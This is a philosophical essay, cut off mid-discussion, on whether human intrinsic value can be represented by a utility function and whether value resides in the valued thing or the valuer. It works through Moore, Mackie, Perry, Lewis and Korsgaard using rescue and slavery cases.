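# Intrinsic human value and utility: whether a person's worth can be written as a utility function, and whether value lies in the valued or the valuer

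## The question and the terms it uses

People commonly say that human beings have value in themselves, and not merely for what they do or produce. Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about what this means and where such value comes from. Decision theory, the study of how to choose among options, represents what matters with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better-ranked options. It is hard to say whether a utility function can express a person's value, partly because "value in itself" has several meanings and "utility" has at least three. Philosophers also disagree about whether value is a property of the person valued, a product of whoever does the valuing, or a relation between them.

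### A boat and two rocks

Ana is stranded on one rock, and Ben and Carla are on another. The rising tide will drown anyone still there at high water, and the only boat can reach either rock in time but not both. All three are strangers to the person steering it, none is to blame for the situation, and each has about as much life ahead as the others.

Elizabeth Anscombe described the original case in 1967. Her version, as Woollard (2014) restates it, has five people on one rock and one on the other. A Pomona College teaching page uses two against one. Pummer (2022), in *Saving the Many or the Few*, has three swimmers drowning on one side and one on the other. He notes that many people think the rescuer must save the greater number when all are innocent strangers with similar interests at stake. Critics dispute that verdict, which depends on whether value adds up across people.

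We must first ask what it means to say that one person has value. If Ben and Carla were safe at home, nearly everyone would agree that the boat should fetch Ana. So Ana has value, but this might mean that the world is better with her in it, that her life is worth something to her, that people care about her, or that there are things nobody may do to her. Suppose someone writes a 1 beside each of the three names. Ana's 1 could measure how much good her survival adds to the world, how well her life would go, or how much the rescuer wants to save her. It could also mean only that she counts as much as Ben does. Adding Ben's 1 and Carla's 1 to get 2 makes sense on some of these interpretations but not on others.

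### Intrinsic, final and instrumental value

One might say that helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, and that satisfying their needs is good because it gives them pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, revised June 2025) uses this example to show that such a chain of reasons must end at something that "just is" good. Whatever ends the chain has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake. Ana's happiness is a natural example.

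Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to something else. The boat has instrumental value because it can bring people off the rocks. A thing can have instrumental value without anyone noticing. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the example of penicillin, which was useful for millennia before anyone discovered what it could do. People can also value a thing in a way that doesn't match the value it has, as when a miser values money for its own sake although money is only a means.

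Intrinsic value is the value a thing has because of its own internal properties, regardless of its relations to other things. The usual candidate is a pleasant experience. If it is good because it is pleasant, its goodness depends on what the experience is like, not on its surroundings. G. E. Moore, who made this idea central to his ethics in 1903, judged whether a thing had intrinsic value by imagining it existing entirely alone.

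Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, an essay first published in 1983, argues that intrinsic value and final value are different, though philosophers treated them as the same for most of the history of ethics. On her account, the opposite of final value is instrumental value, while the opposite of intrinsic value is extrinsic value, which a thing gets from something outside itself. If she is right, a thing could be good for its own sake and still owe that goodness to its relations to other things.

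Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) use Princess Diana's dress as an example in *A Distinction in Value*. A perfect copy would have the same cloth and cut, but admirers value the original because it belonged to Diana. One might object that they then value the dress only as a means to a connection with a famous person. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a connection may explain how people came to value the dress without being what they now value it for. A follower of W. D. Ross, who held that only facts can be good for their own sake, would instead assign this value to the fact that the dress plays a certain role in people's lives. The dress would then have only derivative value, and the example would no longer show that a thing can have final value that is not intrinsic.

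Texts also use these words differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows tradition in using "intrinsic value" for anything valuable for its own sake, whatever explains that value. For people, it matters a lot whether the term also specifies the explanation, because someone may be sure that Ana matters for her own sake without knowing whether this is due to her internal characteristics or her relation to something else.

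### The person, her welfare and her usefulness

In a variation of the case, Carla is the only doctor on the coast, and several of her patients will die if she drowns. Their lives are a reason to send the boat to her rock. This reason concerns Carla's usefulness to others, which is instrumental value, and it would disappear if a second doctor moved nearby.

Ben is in chronic pain, and his remaining years will go less well for him than Ana's will for her. This is a fact about his welfare, which is how well his life goes for him. It may affect how much he would gain from being rescued. But it doesn't follow that he is worth less than Ana, and most people would strongly resist that conclusion. They don't think a person's worth rises and falls with their welfare.

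In practice people confuse these things. Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?*, observes that people judging rescue cases tend to allow for special facts that would make a death seem better or worse, such as that no one loved the victim. But if no one loves Ana, that is a fact about her importance to other people. It bears on how well her life goes for her only insofar as loneliness makes it worse, and it bears even less on what she herself is worth. Langton describes a schemer who treats a person as a mere tool for his plans. He might estimate her usefulness perfectly and still be wrong about her value.

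Welfare can differ from goodness in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, a villain in good health. His health is good for him, but one might deny that it is a good thing, or even call it a bad thing, without denying that it benefits him. So John's health can be evaluated in at least two ways, and neither is an evaluation of John himself.

None of this proves that a person's value is independent of welfare. Kraut, writing about a book by the philosopher Nandi Theunissen, takes her to hold that the components of human well-being, whatever they are, ground what people morally owe to one another. That is a substantial thesis, and it needs an argument because a person's value and their welfare are distinct ideas. If welfare were all that mattered, Ana would be fungible, meaning that nothing of value would be lost by replacing her with a newcomer whose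 life would go equally well.

### What "utility" means

In ordinary English "utility" means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed it to the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" (quoted in Broome 1991, *Utility*). Strictly, the boat has utility in Bentham's sense, and Ana's relief when she climbs aboard is what the utility produces. Later economists used the word for the product instead of the tendency, so a person's "utility" came to mean her own pleasure or welfare. Most people now associate this meaning with Bentham.

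Modern decision theory uses "utility" in a different sense. As Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, a person's utility function represents her preferences. One thing has greater utility than another if and only if she prefers it. Suppose the rescuer would rather save Ben and Carla than save Ana, and would rather save Ana than nobody. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 99 and −5. The first set doesn't show that Ana is worth half as much as Ben and Carla together, since the second set is just as correct. A utility function would represent the rescuer's preferences even if she chose out of spite.

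The numbers carry more information when the options involve risk. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can choose the numbers so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Broome shows that these numbers need not measure how much good each result does her. Suppose that how good a day is for someone equals the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy, and that she can have either one hour for certain or an even chance of two hours or none. Both options average one hour, but she may sensibly prefer the certain hour. Her preference fits expected utility theory if, say, her utility is the square root of the hours, because the certain hour then has a utility of 1 and the gamble an expected utility of about 0.71. In that case she maximises expected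 utility, but her utility is not proportional to her good.

The economist Kenneth Arrow similarly warned in 1951 that the convenience of a utility scale gives it no special ethical significance. One could replace the scale by its square and describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root of the new scale. John Harsanyi, another economist, held that these utilities do belong in ethics because they express how important people's needs and interests are to them. Broome thinks Harsanyi was misled here by the word "utility", but adds that Harsanyi's own work contains a much better argument for the same conclusion.

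Utility can also mean the quantity that a moral theory tells people to maximise. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome defines utilitarianism as the view that the right thing to do is whatever produces the most good. Economists often write the total as a sum, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where each u is one person's welfare. If rescue would give each of the three the same gain in welfare, g, then the trip to Ana's rock adds g and the trip to the other rock adds 2g, so utilitarianism would send the boat to Ben and Carla. That conclusion depends on the moral theory and does not follow from the fact that the rescuer's preferences have a numerical representation. Inferring "she ought to maximise total utility" from "she has a utility function" uses "utility" in two different senses.

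### Whether value belongs to the valuer

A valuer is a being that can care about things and hold ends for their own sake. To say that value belongs to the valuer could mean, first, that value is attitude-dependent: things have value only because some actual or idealised valuer values them. Thomas Hobbes thought that desire makes its object good and aversion makes it bad. Such a view need not make all value extrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen compare it to chess. The position on the board determines whether a move is legal, but it does so because of human conventions, which are not on the board. In the same way, people's attitudes might give Ana value even though the features they value her for are all internal to her.

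Relational value, by contrast, consists in being good for someone, and it does not have to depend on anyone's attitude. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, argues that everything good must be good for someone. Her example is a carrot, which is good for a rabbit because it meets the rabbit's nutritional needs, whether or not the rabbit has any opinion about nutrition, but does nothing for a cat. "Good for" also does not mean "useful". Chokvasin, also discussing Theunissen's book, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that relational goods "should not be confused with instrumental goods". Happiness, for example, is good for Ana, but not as a means to anything further.

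The claim could also be about the bearers of value, the things that have it, and mean that valuers are themselves valuable. Walden summarises one argument for this. Aspirin and motor oil are valuable because they are good for something, and a chain of such dependence has to end in something whose value does not depend on being good for anything else. According to the argument, the chain ends with valuers. Attitude-dependence alone does not establish this conclusion. Langton points out that the source of a good thing may not itself be good, since war can produce good poets.

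A single example separates the three readings. Langton writes about Maria von Herbert, a student of Kant's philosophy. Herbert first wrote to Kant in 1791, after a love affair had failed, and told him in a second letter that nothing attracted her any more. Imagine Ana in a similar condition on her rock. She doesn't care whether she ever recovers, and nobody else has thought about it. All she still cares about is that a certain lifeless crater on the Moon should stay as it is, and she cares about this for its own sake. She will never see the crater, and its survival will benefit no one.

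If value depends on actual attitudes, the crater's survival has value and Ana's recovery has none. If value consists in being good for someone, Ana's recovery has value whatever she thinks of it, and the crater's survival has none because it does nobody any good. If value lies in the valuer, the valuable thing is Ana herself, who can still care about things and have ends even in a month when she hardly does. Someone who holds this last view could take either side about the crater.

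A defender of attitude-dependence can reply that the attitudes that count are idealised ones, such as those Ana would have if her depression lifted. Her recovery would then have value because a healthier Ana would want it. On the relational view, that explanation is backwards, since she would want it because it is good for her. Theunissen combines readings, holding that human beings have value because they are able to be good for themselves.

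A utility function would represent something different on each reading. Attitudes can supply a ranking, which is what decision theory represents, and relational value suggests a measure of welfare. If the valuable thing is Ana herself, it is less clear what the function should represent, because it assigns numbers to options and a person is not an option. The state of affairs "Ana survives" is an option, but its value may differ from Ana's.

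## Whether value belongs to the thing valued

Read most literally, "Ana has value in herself" means that her value is a fact about her, like her height, which other people's opinions cannot change. Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, tried to state exactly what this reading requires. He noticed that people who call goodness "objective" usually want more than the word means. Suppose someone holds that one type of human being is "better" than another if evolution tends to increase its numbers. Goodness would then be fully objective, because it would not depend on anyone's feelings. But people who dislike subjective accounts of goodness would dislike this one just as much, because under other natural laws the better type would be the worse. Moore concluded that they want a thing's goodness to depend on what the thing is like and not on its circumstances.

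### Moore's definition and the isolation test

On Moore's definition, a kind of value is intrinsic if a thing's own nature settles whether the thing has it, and how much of it. A thing that stays the same must then keep the same value whatever happens around it, and anything exactly like it must have exactly the same value. If V(x, w) stands for the value of x in circumstances w, this comes to:

V(x, w) = V(y, w′) whenever x in w is exactly like y in w′.

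Moore meant "must" strictly. Exact duplicates would have to be equal in value even in a universe with quite different laws of nature. A claim only about actual duplicates would be too weak, since it would be trivially true if every valuable thing happened to be unique. Moore compared value to the color of a yellow patch, because any patch exactly like it would also be yellow, whatever the laws of nature. Being surrounded by a red ring is also an objective feature of a patch, but an exact duplicate could lack it. Moore thought that being the object of someone's attitude is like being surrounded by the ring. If Ben admires Ana, a perfect duplicate of Ana might exist in a universe without Ben. So Moore held that no intrinsic value can be subjective.

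In *The Ideal*, a chapter of his 1903 book *Principia Ethica*, Moore tests whether a thing has such value by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation" and judging whether its existence would still be good. This guards against mistaking a necessary means for something good in itself. A rescue boat alone in the universe, for example, would be worthless because it would have nobody to carry. The test also guards against assuming that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. When Moore compared a quantity of pleasure on its own with an enjoyment containing the same quantity, the enjoyment could seem much better, or sometimes much worse. Pleasure therefore need not supply all the value of a good experience, even if every good experience contains it.

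The test is awkward to apply to people. Ana, alone in an empty universe, would soon be desperate, and then she would no longer be exactly like the Ana on the rock. The test requires us to hold her inner life fixed while removing everything that sustains it. When Moore applied it in *The Ideal*, he concluded that "certain states of consciousness", roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects, are by far the most valuable things. So we can accept Moore's account of what intrinsic value is and still doubt that Ana herself, as opposed to her affections and enjoyments, has any.

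A further difficulty is that whoever imagines the lonely object judges it with her own attitudes. If she finds it good, that shows that she values the thing considered on its own, but not that it would have been good if she and everyone else had cared about different things.

Parsons (2016), in *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, gives an unusual argument for why internal properties matter to value. Suppose we call a thing valuable if it has some property such that it is good for there to be things with that property. Ana is happy, and it is good for there to be happy people, so Ana is valuable. But if anyone is happy, then every object, including the Moon, has the odd property of being such that someone is happy. Things with that property exist exactly when happy people do, so it seems equally good for there to be such things, and the Moon counts as valuable too. Parsons, whose own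 example is a piece of chocolate, thinks this argument is sound and explains why we need the notion of intrinsic value. If we count only internal properties, Ana's happiness no longer makes the Moon valuable, because being such that someone is happy is not internal to the Moon.

### Whether such a property would be too strange to exist

Moore made a concession his critics could use when he said that a complete description of a thing's internal properties would not mention its value, even though the thing's nature fixes how good it is. Yellowness, by contrast, is part of the description of a yellow thing. He needed this distinction because he rejected the view that "good" just means something like "is a state of pleasure". But it left goodness in a class of properties that he called "perhaps unique", and he admitted that he could not say what set them apart or what kind of necessity tied them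 to a thing's nature.

J. L. Mackie agreed that such properties would be unique but drew the opposite conclusion. His *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the claim that there are no objective values. Berker, in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, points out that "value" here covers more than goodness, and he disputes the common reading of Mackie as a nihilist about morality. In outline, Mackie's "argument from queerness" is that objective values would have features that nothing else we have reason to believe in has, so we shouldn't believe in them.

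Mackie's objection to objective values can't be only that they are strange. Hallvard Lillehammer remarks in *The Argument from Queerness* that people who accept Mackie's scientific picture of the world already believe in quarks and black holes. A participant in a seminar recorded in Pomona College's *Senior Literature Review Fall 2018* (2018) also noted that everything is unique in some way. The argument therefore depends on which features Mackie had in mind, and Lillehammer distinguishes several.

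Mackie assumed that anyone who recognised an objective value would be motivated by it, and it is hard to see how a thing that exists independently of our attitudes could do that. Some philosophers reply that recognising value doesn't guarantee motivation. They point to the amoralist, who knows what is right and doesn't care. Moore can give this reply too, since his definition doesn't mention motivation.

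Another is the power to give people reasons regardless of what they want. Mackie wrote that a wrong action would need to have "not-to-be-doneness somehow built into it" (quoted in lecture notes from Harvard, 2018). The usual reply is that logic and evidence also give people such reasons. If Ben sees the tide rising, he has a reason to believe that it is rising, even if he would rather not believe it. Mackie's defenders still accept reasons for belief, so they can't object to all reasons of this kind. Lillehammer thinks the reply succeeds against the unrestricted argument, but he doubts how much more it shows. Rules of evidence may bind only people who already aim at the truth. Even if they bind everyone, they may require only consistency, which implies nothing about whether it is bad for Ana to drown.

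The most direct objection to Moore concerns how value depends on ordinary facts. He held that two people exactly alike must be equally valuable, yet a person's value doesn't follow logically from a description of her. Moore therefore needs to explain why the same description couldn't go with a different value in another possible world. One reply is that mental states depend on the body in a similar way, and nobody doubts mental states on that account. The comparison is imperfect, because we can imagine minds made of something other than ordinary matter, but it is hard to imagine value that rests on no ordinary facts. Other philosophers avoid the problem by identifying value with some natural property, as chemists identify water with H₂O. Value then belongs to the thing in an unmysterious way, but it is no longer the irreducible property that Moore believed in and Mackie attacked.

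Mackie added that we would need a special faculty to detect objective values. The comparison with logic is a stronger reply here. We grasp some simple logical truths without inferring them from anything else, and no one supposes that this takes a special faculty. Mackie's argument gives good reason to want an explanation of the tie that Moore left unexplained, but it doesn't show that none exists.

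### Disagreement, and what explains what

Mackie's other argument starts from the variety of moral codes. His example, in an extract from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), is monogamy. People approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, he thought, and not the other way round. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Moral codes differ greatly between societies.
2. The hypothesis that codes reflect ways of life explains these differences better than the hypothesis that people perceive objective values, most of them badly.
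3. So the differences count against objective values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* describes two common replies. Opponents may deny that moral disagreement runs as deep as it appears, since different customs can apply the same basic principle in different conditions. Or they may accept the disagreement and deny that the absence of moral facts best explains it. In the case of slavery, for example, slaveholders' obvious interest in believing that slaves were worthless explains why they believed it, but also how they could have missed an obvious fact about the slaves' worth. Mackie could answer that a different way of life explains the abolitionists' belief just as well. To prefer one side, we need some reason to think that its way of life made people better judges, and the disagreement alone doesn't supply one.

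People's needs, upbringing and history can explain why they value what they do, so objective values seem unnecessary to the explanation. A review in The New York Review of Books credits the philosopher Gilbert Harman with developing this objection at length. The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined two worlds in which people value exactly the same things, although only one contains objective values, and he saw no real difference between them. Mackie, in a passage reprinted on a page of quotations titled *J. L. Mackie*, granted that such a pair of worlds is possible but replied that they differ because only one contains something that "backs up" people's valuing. But if the pair is possible, objective values make no difference to what anyone values, and nobody's valuing is evidence for them.

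A defender of Moore can reply that people usually explain why they value something by what they find in it. If Carla is asked why she values her friend, she will mention the friend's courage or humour, not a fact about herself. Critics answer that courage and humour explain her attitude and that goodness adds nothing to the explanation. They seem right about what causes the attitude, but it doesn't follow that valuing creates value. An attitude can have a full causal explanation and still be correct or mistaken, just as a person's arithmetical beliefs can be caused by her schooling and still be true or false. So the explanatory argument removes one source of evidence for objective values without establishing a rival account of what value is.

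### Hume, Perry and Lewis

The rival accounts start with what valuing is and define value in terms of it. David Hume gave the classic version in the eighteenth century. He suggested that someone who examines a wilful murder will find passions, motives and actions, but no further fact that is its wickedness. The observer finds the wickedness only by looking inward and noticing a feeling of disapproval. Hume described taste as "gilding or staining" natural objects with colours borrowed from feeling. He thought value depended on more than a passing mood, because people correct their feelings by taking a more general point of view. This lets them praise an enemy's courage even though it harms them.

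The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry dropped the correction and proposed, in *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, that a thing has value "when it is the object of an interest — any interest". By interest he meant all attitudes for or against something, such as liking, loving, fearing and avoiding. More precisely, he defined an interest as a course of events determined by someone's expectation of its outcome. Peace has value, for example, because people expect certain acts to bring it about and perform them for that reason. The interest need not be selfish, since a nurse's wish for her patient's recovery counts as much as her wish for wages.

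Perry thought people mean too many different things by "value" for a theorist to report a single shared meaning. The theorist has to choose one that fits ordinary usage reasonably well, is logically coherent and describes the facts of life. Perry also warned that "to value" a thing can mean either to make it valuable, by caring about it, or to judge that it is already valuable. It is trivially true that people value things in the second sense, but it doesn't follow that they make things valuable, as Perry's theory claims.

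The theory has the odd result that a torturer's interest in his victim's pain gives the pain value. Perry can reply that this is value only in the most general sense and that moral value requires more. David Lewis instead restricted which attitudes count as valuing. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) schematically defines values as exactly those things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. By valuing he meant wanting to want something. An addict may badly want a drug without valuing it, because he wishes he didn't want it. For Lewis, conditions are ideal when we imagine as fully and vividly as possible what having the thing would be like.

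Lewis called the theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of attitudes, but people can still be wrong about value if their imagination is poor. The theory also avoids Mackie's complaint, since it requires only facts about human psychology. Smith (1989) offers a similar theory of rightness, which he thinks one could derive partly from a theory of value, and lists Roderick Firth's ideal observer proposal as a related view.

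All such theories need an account of who "we" are. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) considers the possibility that people would respond differently from one another even under the stated conditions. In that case, nothing might be a value, or each group might have its own values. Neither option is attractive for someone who wants to say simply that Ana matters.

### One argument or two

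Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, has a short diagnosis of why value seems to lie in things. In *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, he recalls old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. An artist called Fred explains that of course the monster prefers her to its own kind, since it can see that she has soft skin and not slimy scales. Fred treats attractiveness as a function of one argument, the woman:

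Sexiness: Entity → [0, ∞)

when it is a function of two:

Sexiness: Admirer, Entity → [0, ∞).

Fred doesn't mention who admires a thing because he is always the one admiring it. Someone who says that a person simply has value may be doing the same. She feels concern for that person, doesn't notice that the concern is her own, and mistakes it for a feature of the person.

The diagnosis explains what is wrong with Fred's prediction about the monster, but Yudkowsky also shows how to get a one-place function back. If the admirer is fixed as Fred, a step programmers call "currying", the result is a definite way of rating women, which Yudkowsky labels Sexiness_20934. The monster's way of rating is Sexiness_72546. The woman scores 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on the monster's, and everyone, including Fred and the monster, can agree on both numbers. A utility function in decision theory is usually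 one-place for the same reason: it rates options with one agent's preferences already fixed.

Fixing the admirer can give two different properties. The first is being attractive to Fred, which the woman would lose if his tastes changed or he died. The second is scoring 5 on Sexiness_20934, which she would keep whatever happened to Fred. Parsons observes that being famous is as much a one-place property as being cubical, although a person is famous only because of other people. So a one-place property need not be internal to the thing that has it. Even Fred's fixed function may not rate only internal features, since the clues it uses include signs of status.

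Something can be a relation between two things and still be objective. A building is on the left only for people travelling in a certain direction, but it really is on their left. Moore discussed an evolutionary account of "better" that also made it a relation to circumstances, and he thought that account entirely objective.

A more basic problem is that Yudkowsky's example doesn't show whether value is like attractiveness. Value might instead be like weight. How heavy a box seems depends on who lifts it, so there is a two-place function from lifters and boxes to estimates, but the box also has a weight that the estimates are about. Moore never denied that people value things to different degrees, but he thought they could be right or wrong about a thing's value. The two-place function doesn't settle whether they can.

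Currying also exposes a gap in Moore's argument. He thought that a value that depends on attitudes could never be intrinsic, because a duplicate of the valued thing might exist in a universe where people felt differently or where there were no people. But suppose that "value" refers to the standards we actually have, and that under those standards a thing's rating depends only on its internal features. Exact duplicates then have the same rating in every universe, including those where nobody shares our standards. Such a value meets Moore's formal condition, even though our attitudes determine which standards the word refers to. So the condition alone can't settle whether value belongs to the thing or comes from the valuer.

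### A person whom nobody values

Dina is a slave in a society that considers slaves worthless. Nobody there cares about her for her own sake. If she ran away, her owner would pay to get her back, but only as he would pay to recover a plough. Most people today would say that Dina is worth as much as her owner and that her whole society is wrong about her.

Moore's account of intrinsic value fits this judgement easily, because on his account any value Dina has by nature is the same in every society. In *Inventing Right and Wrong*, Mackie points out that universal agreement in valuing something would not make its value objective, and that objective value would not require such agreement. He thinks there is no objective value, for Dina or for anyone else. He can still condemn slavery, because he thinks people can go on making moral judgements much as before, but he can't claim that the condemnation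 is supported by anything beyond people's concern.

Perry's definition gives Dina the wrong kind of value. Her owner takes an interest in her, which makes her valuable as his property. If others despise her, she also has negative value. On this account, her society has made no mistake about her worth to it. Perry could say that her society has neglected many interests, including hers, and that morality requires people to take these into account. That is a reason to treat Dina better, but it doesn't show that she has value for her own sake.

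A defender of attitude-dependence might appeal to idealised valuers. If the owner vividly imagined Dina's life from the inside, he might want to care about her. But slaveholders lived alongside slaves for generations and many were unmoved, and a cruel man may imagine suffering very well and enjoy it. The defender could reply that such a man isn't an ideal judge because he fails to respond to Dina's worth. But then her worth explains whose attitudes count, and the theory no longer explains her worth by attitudes. To avoid this circle, the defender has to describe ideal conditions without mentioning her worth, and then hope that everyone in those conditions would value her. Egan's problem is that some people might not value her even then.

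The defender could instead define value by our actual attitudes. We value people in Dina's position, so by our standard she has value, even in her own society. This improves on simpler theories because Dina would not have become worthless if we had all come to despise slaves, since by "value" we mean the standard we have now. But her owner can define value by his own attitudes, and it is equally true that she is worthless by his standard. If the defender and the owner each speak only of their own standard, they don't contradict each other, although they certainly seem to. Lewis says that his theory doesn't quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things values, "but it comes too close for comfort". In Dina's case, the discomfort is that we can call the owner cruel and act to stop him, but we can't say that he has missed anything about her that isn't already built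 into our standard.

The simplest reply is that Dina values herself. She hides food, resents her beatings and wants to live. If any interest confers value, hers does, and some writers on animal ethics define a creature's intrinsic value as the value it places on its own existence. On this view, nearly everyone always has value. But it isn't obvious why one woman's concern for herself should outweigh the contempt of everyone around her, if concern and contempt are both just attitudes. Wanting food is also different from valuing oneself. On Perry's account, Dina's hunger gives value to bread, but she gives value to herself only if she cares about herself.

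Suppose Dina has come to believe, as everyone says, that she has no worth. She still loves her daughter, and would give her own life for the child's without thinking that anything had been lost. On Moore's view, this makes no difference to her worth, and a theory that ties worth to our present attitudes gives the same result. But if her worth depended on her own attitude to herself, her society would have destroyed it by persuading her that she had none. That is very hard to accept, since persuading her seems to be a further wrong done to someone who matters. One could appeal instead to how Dina would see herself if she were free and well informed, but then one has to explain why that opinion should count for more than her present one. The natural answer is that she would see herself more accurately, but a theory that makes attitudes the source of value can't give that answer.

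The example of a newborn slave makes the point without relying on damaged self-respect. She has no expectations about her future, so she takes no interest in it in Perry's sense. She also has no opinion of herself to idealise, except one she might form years later. If neither her mother nor anyone else around her wants her, the only attitudes that could give her value are those of people outside her society or people who might have existed.

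### Nature without valuers

Environmental philosophers have had a similar argument about forests and species. McShane (2007), in *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn’t Give Up on Intrinsic Value*, describes Holmes Rolston's view that value exists in nature independently of any conscious mind. This view resembles Moore's in structure, except that Rolston takes value to be a natural property, like being made of carbon. Moore compared a beautiful world with an ugly one, neither of which anyone would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Later in the same book, he wrote that unseen beauty was worth very little compared with the enjoyment of beauty.

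Rolston's critics give several reasons for dropping the idea. Anthony Weston and Bruce Morito think the claim that a thing has value apart from its relations fits badly with ecology, which shows how much living things depend on one another. They seem to confuse two kinds of dependence. A wolf depends on its prey to survive, but it doesn't follow that the wolf's value, if it has any, consists in a relation to the prey. Bryan Norton objects that Rolston's values would have to exist before anyone had concepts, and so could have no support from experience. McShane replies that water also existed before anyone had a concept of it, yet our claims about water rest on experience. This reply defeats Norton's inference, but Mackie could still say that experience reveals water in a way that it doesn't reveal value.

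Andrew Light and others object to appeals to intrinsic value on practical grounds. They argue that showing how an old forest's destruction would affect people is usually enough to protect it, and that the public finds this more persuasive than talk of intrinsic value. That may be good advice for campaigners, but it doesn't show that forests matter only because of their effects on people. The same advice would sometimes have suited abolitionists, who could argue that slavery was bad for the economy, but it would not have followed that economic harm was what made slavery wrong.

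McShane proposes that to call a thing intrinsically valuable is to say that it merits a certain kind of care. She specifies "merits" because it can make sense to admire someone for reasons unrelated to being admirable, such as having a touchy boss. On this account, a forest can merit care when nobody is there to give it, and Dina merits care even though nobody gives it. The account doesn't treat value as an ingredient of forests, as carbon is. But it relies on facts about which things merit which kinds of care. If those facts hold regardless of what anyone wants, the proposal still has to answer Mackie's question about reasons, and if they don't, it is closer to Lewis's proposal.

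The last case is a forest on a planet that no conscious being ever visits or thinks about. On Perry's definition, it has no value because nobody takes any interest in it. On Lewis's, it may have value if we would value such a forest under ideal conditions, even though no valuer exists there. On Moore's, it has whatever value its nature gives it. Many people who are certain about Dina hesitate here, which suggests that their certainty about her doesn't rest on a general belief that things can have value without a valuer.

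The forest differs from Dina in at least two ways. Nothing matters to the forest, whereas Dina loves her daughter even when she sees no worth in herself. Dina also experiences what happens to her, while the forest doesn't, although its trees can grow well or badly. So Dina's case is strong evidence that a person's worth doesn't depend on what others think of her or on what she thinks of herself. It is much weaker evidence for Moore's view that value needs no connection with a valuer or with anyone's good. On Christine Korsgaard's account, for example, valuing comes before value, yet Dina still matters because she herself values things.

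## Whether people have value because they confer it

Theories that define value by people's attitudes had trouble with Dina because everyone around her had the wrong attitudes. Korsgaard starts instead from what people do. Dina hides food and looks after her daughter, and her owner buys land and plans the harvest, so both act for reasons. Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing their own humanity and everyone else's. If so, the owner is inconsistent unless he values Dina, even though he feels nothing for her.

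The argument began as an interpretation of Immanuel Kant. His Formula of Humanity requires us to treat every human being always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means the capacity to decide on one's ends by rational choice, not the human species. Korsgaard first published the argument in 1986. In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), she restates it and then changes it in ways that affect whether it works.

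### The argument step by step

The original argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent pursues an end only if she takes it to be good.
2. Most of our ends are simply things we want, and such things are not good in themselves.
3. So when we pursue them, we take our own rational choice to be what makes them good.
4. So we must value our capacity for rational choice, since these ends get their value from it.
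5. Other people have the same capacity, so we must value it in them too.

In *The Value of Humanity*, Stern (2011) gives the example of someone who chooses to eat a piece of chocolate cake. She must think eating it is good in some way, but it is implausible that the cake has value by itself. The fact that it would satisfy a desire isn't enough either, because it might do that for someone with bulimia who doesn't regard eating it as good. Perhaps eating the cake is good because it is good for her. But if she thought her life was utterly worthless, it is hard to see why she would count a benefit to herself as a reason to do anything. By treating it as a reason, she shows that she regards herself as valuable.

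Langton suspects that the argument goes wrong at every step, starting with the first. It seems possible to act rationally without thinking one's end good. Ben, waiting for the boat, may throw pebbles at a post just because he feels like it. Korsgaard can reply that "good" need only mean "worth doing", and that Ben must have thought throwing pebbles was worth doing, since he could have resisted the impulse. This reply makes the first step hard to deny but also weakens it. Ben's thinking it worth doing gives nobody else a reason to care whether he hits the post, but by the fifth step Korsgaard needs a kind of goodness that other people have to respect.

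The second step assumes that realism about value is false. Realism is the view that some things are good, or give us reasons, independently of us. Moore would agree that the cake has no value in itself, but he could say that the enjoyment of it does. When a father buys his daughter a toy, Stern notes, a realist can say that her happiness is the reason, whatever the father chooses or thinks of himself. Korsgaard objects that realists can't explain why he must care about her happiness and can only insist that some things are worth caring about. Realists can reply that it is just as mysterious how choosing a thing could make it good. Stern grants Korsgaard's case against realism for the sake of discussion, and says that her argument about value relies heavily on it. She therefore can't use that argument to refute Moore.

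Stern's cake also raises a doubt about the third step. The cake is good for the person because it meets a need or a genuine desire, and it would meet that need whether or not she rationally chose it. So perhaps she values a creature with needs, not the capacity to choose. Stern worries that the argument then leaves open what she must value about herself. She might conclude that she is supremely important simply as the individual she is. Satan could conclude by the same reasoning that his devilish nature is valuable.

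Stern tries to prevent this with Korsgaard's notion of a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Being a father gives a man a reason to buy the toy only if he values being a father. If no such role has value in itself, he can value this one only because having roles gives him reasons to live by. To care about that, he must value himself as a rational agent. Satan would likewise have to value his rationality, but he would not have to value his devilishness. This version is more careful than the original, but its explanation of why people value being parents is strange. Most fathers would say fatherhood matters because their children do, and Korsgaard has to treat that answer as incomplete or as another form of realism.

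### Why the source of value should be valuable

Even if our choices make things good, it doesn't follow that we are good ourselves, any more than someone who paints a wall blue must be blue. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value*, reports a related objection from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni. Even if valuing a plan consists in endorsing it on reflection, a person who endorses a plan has not yet taken any view about the capacity she used to endorse it.

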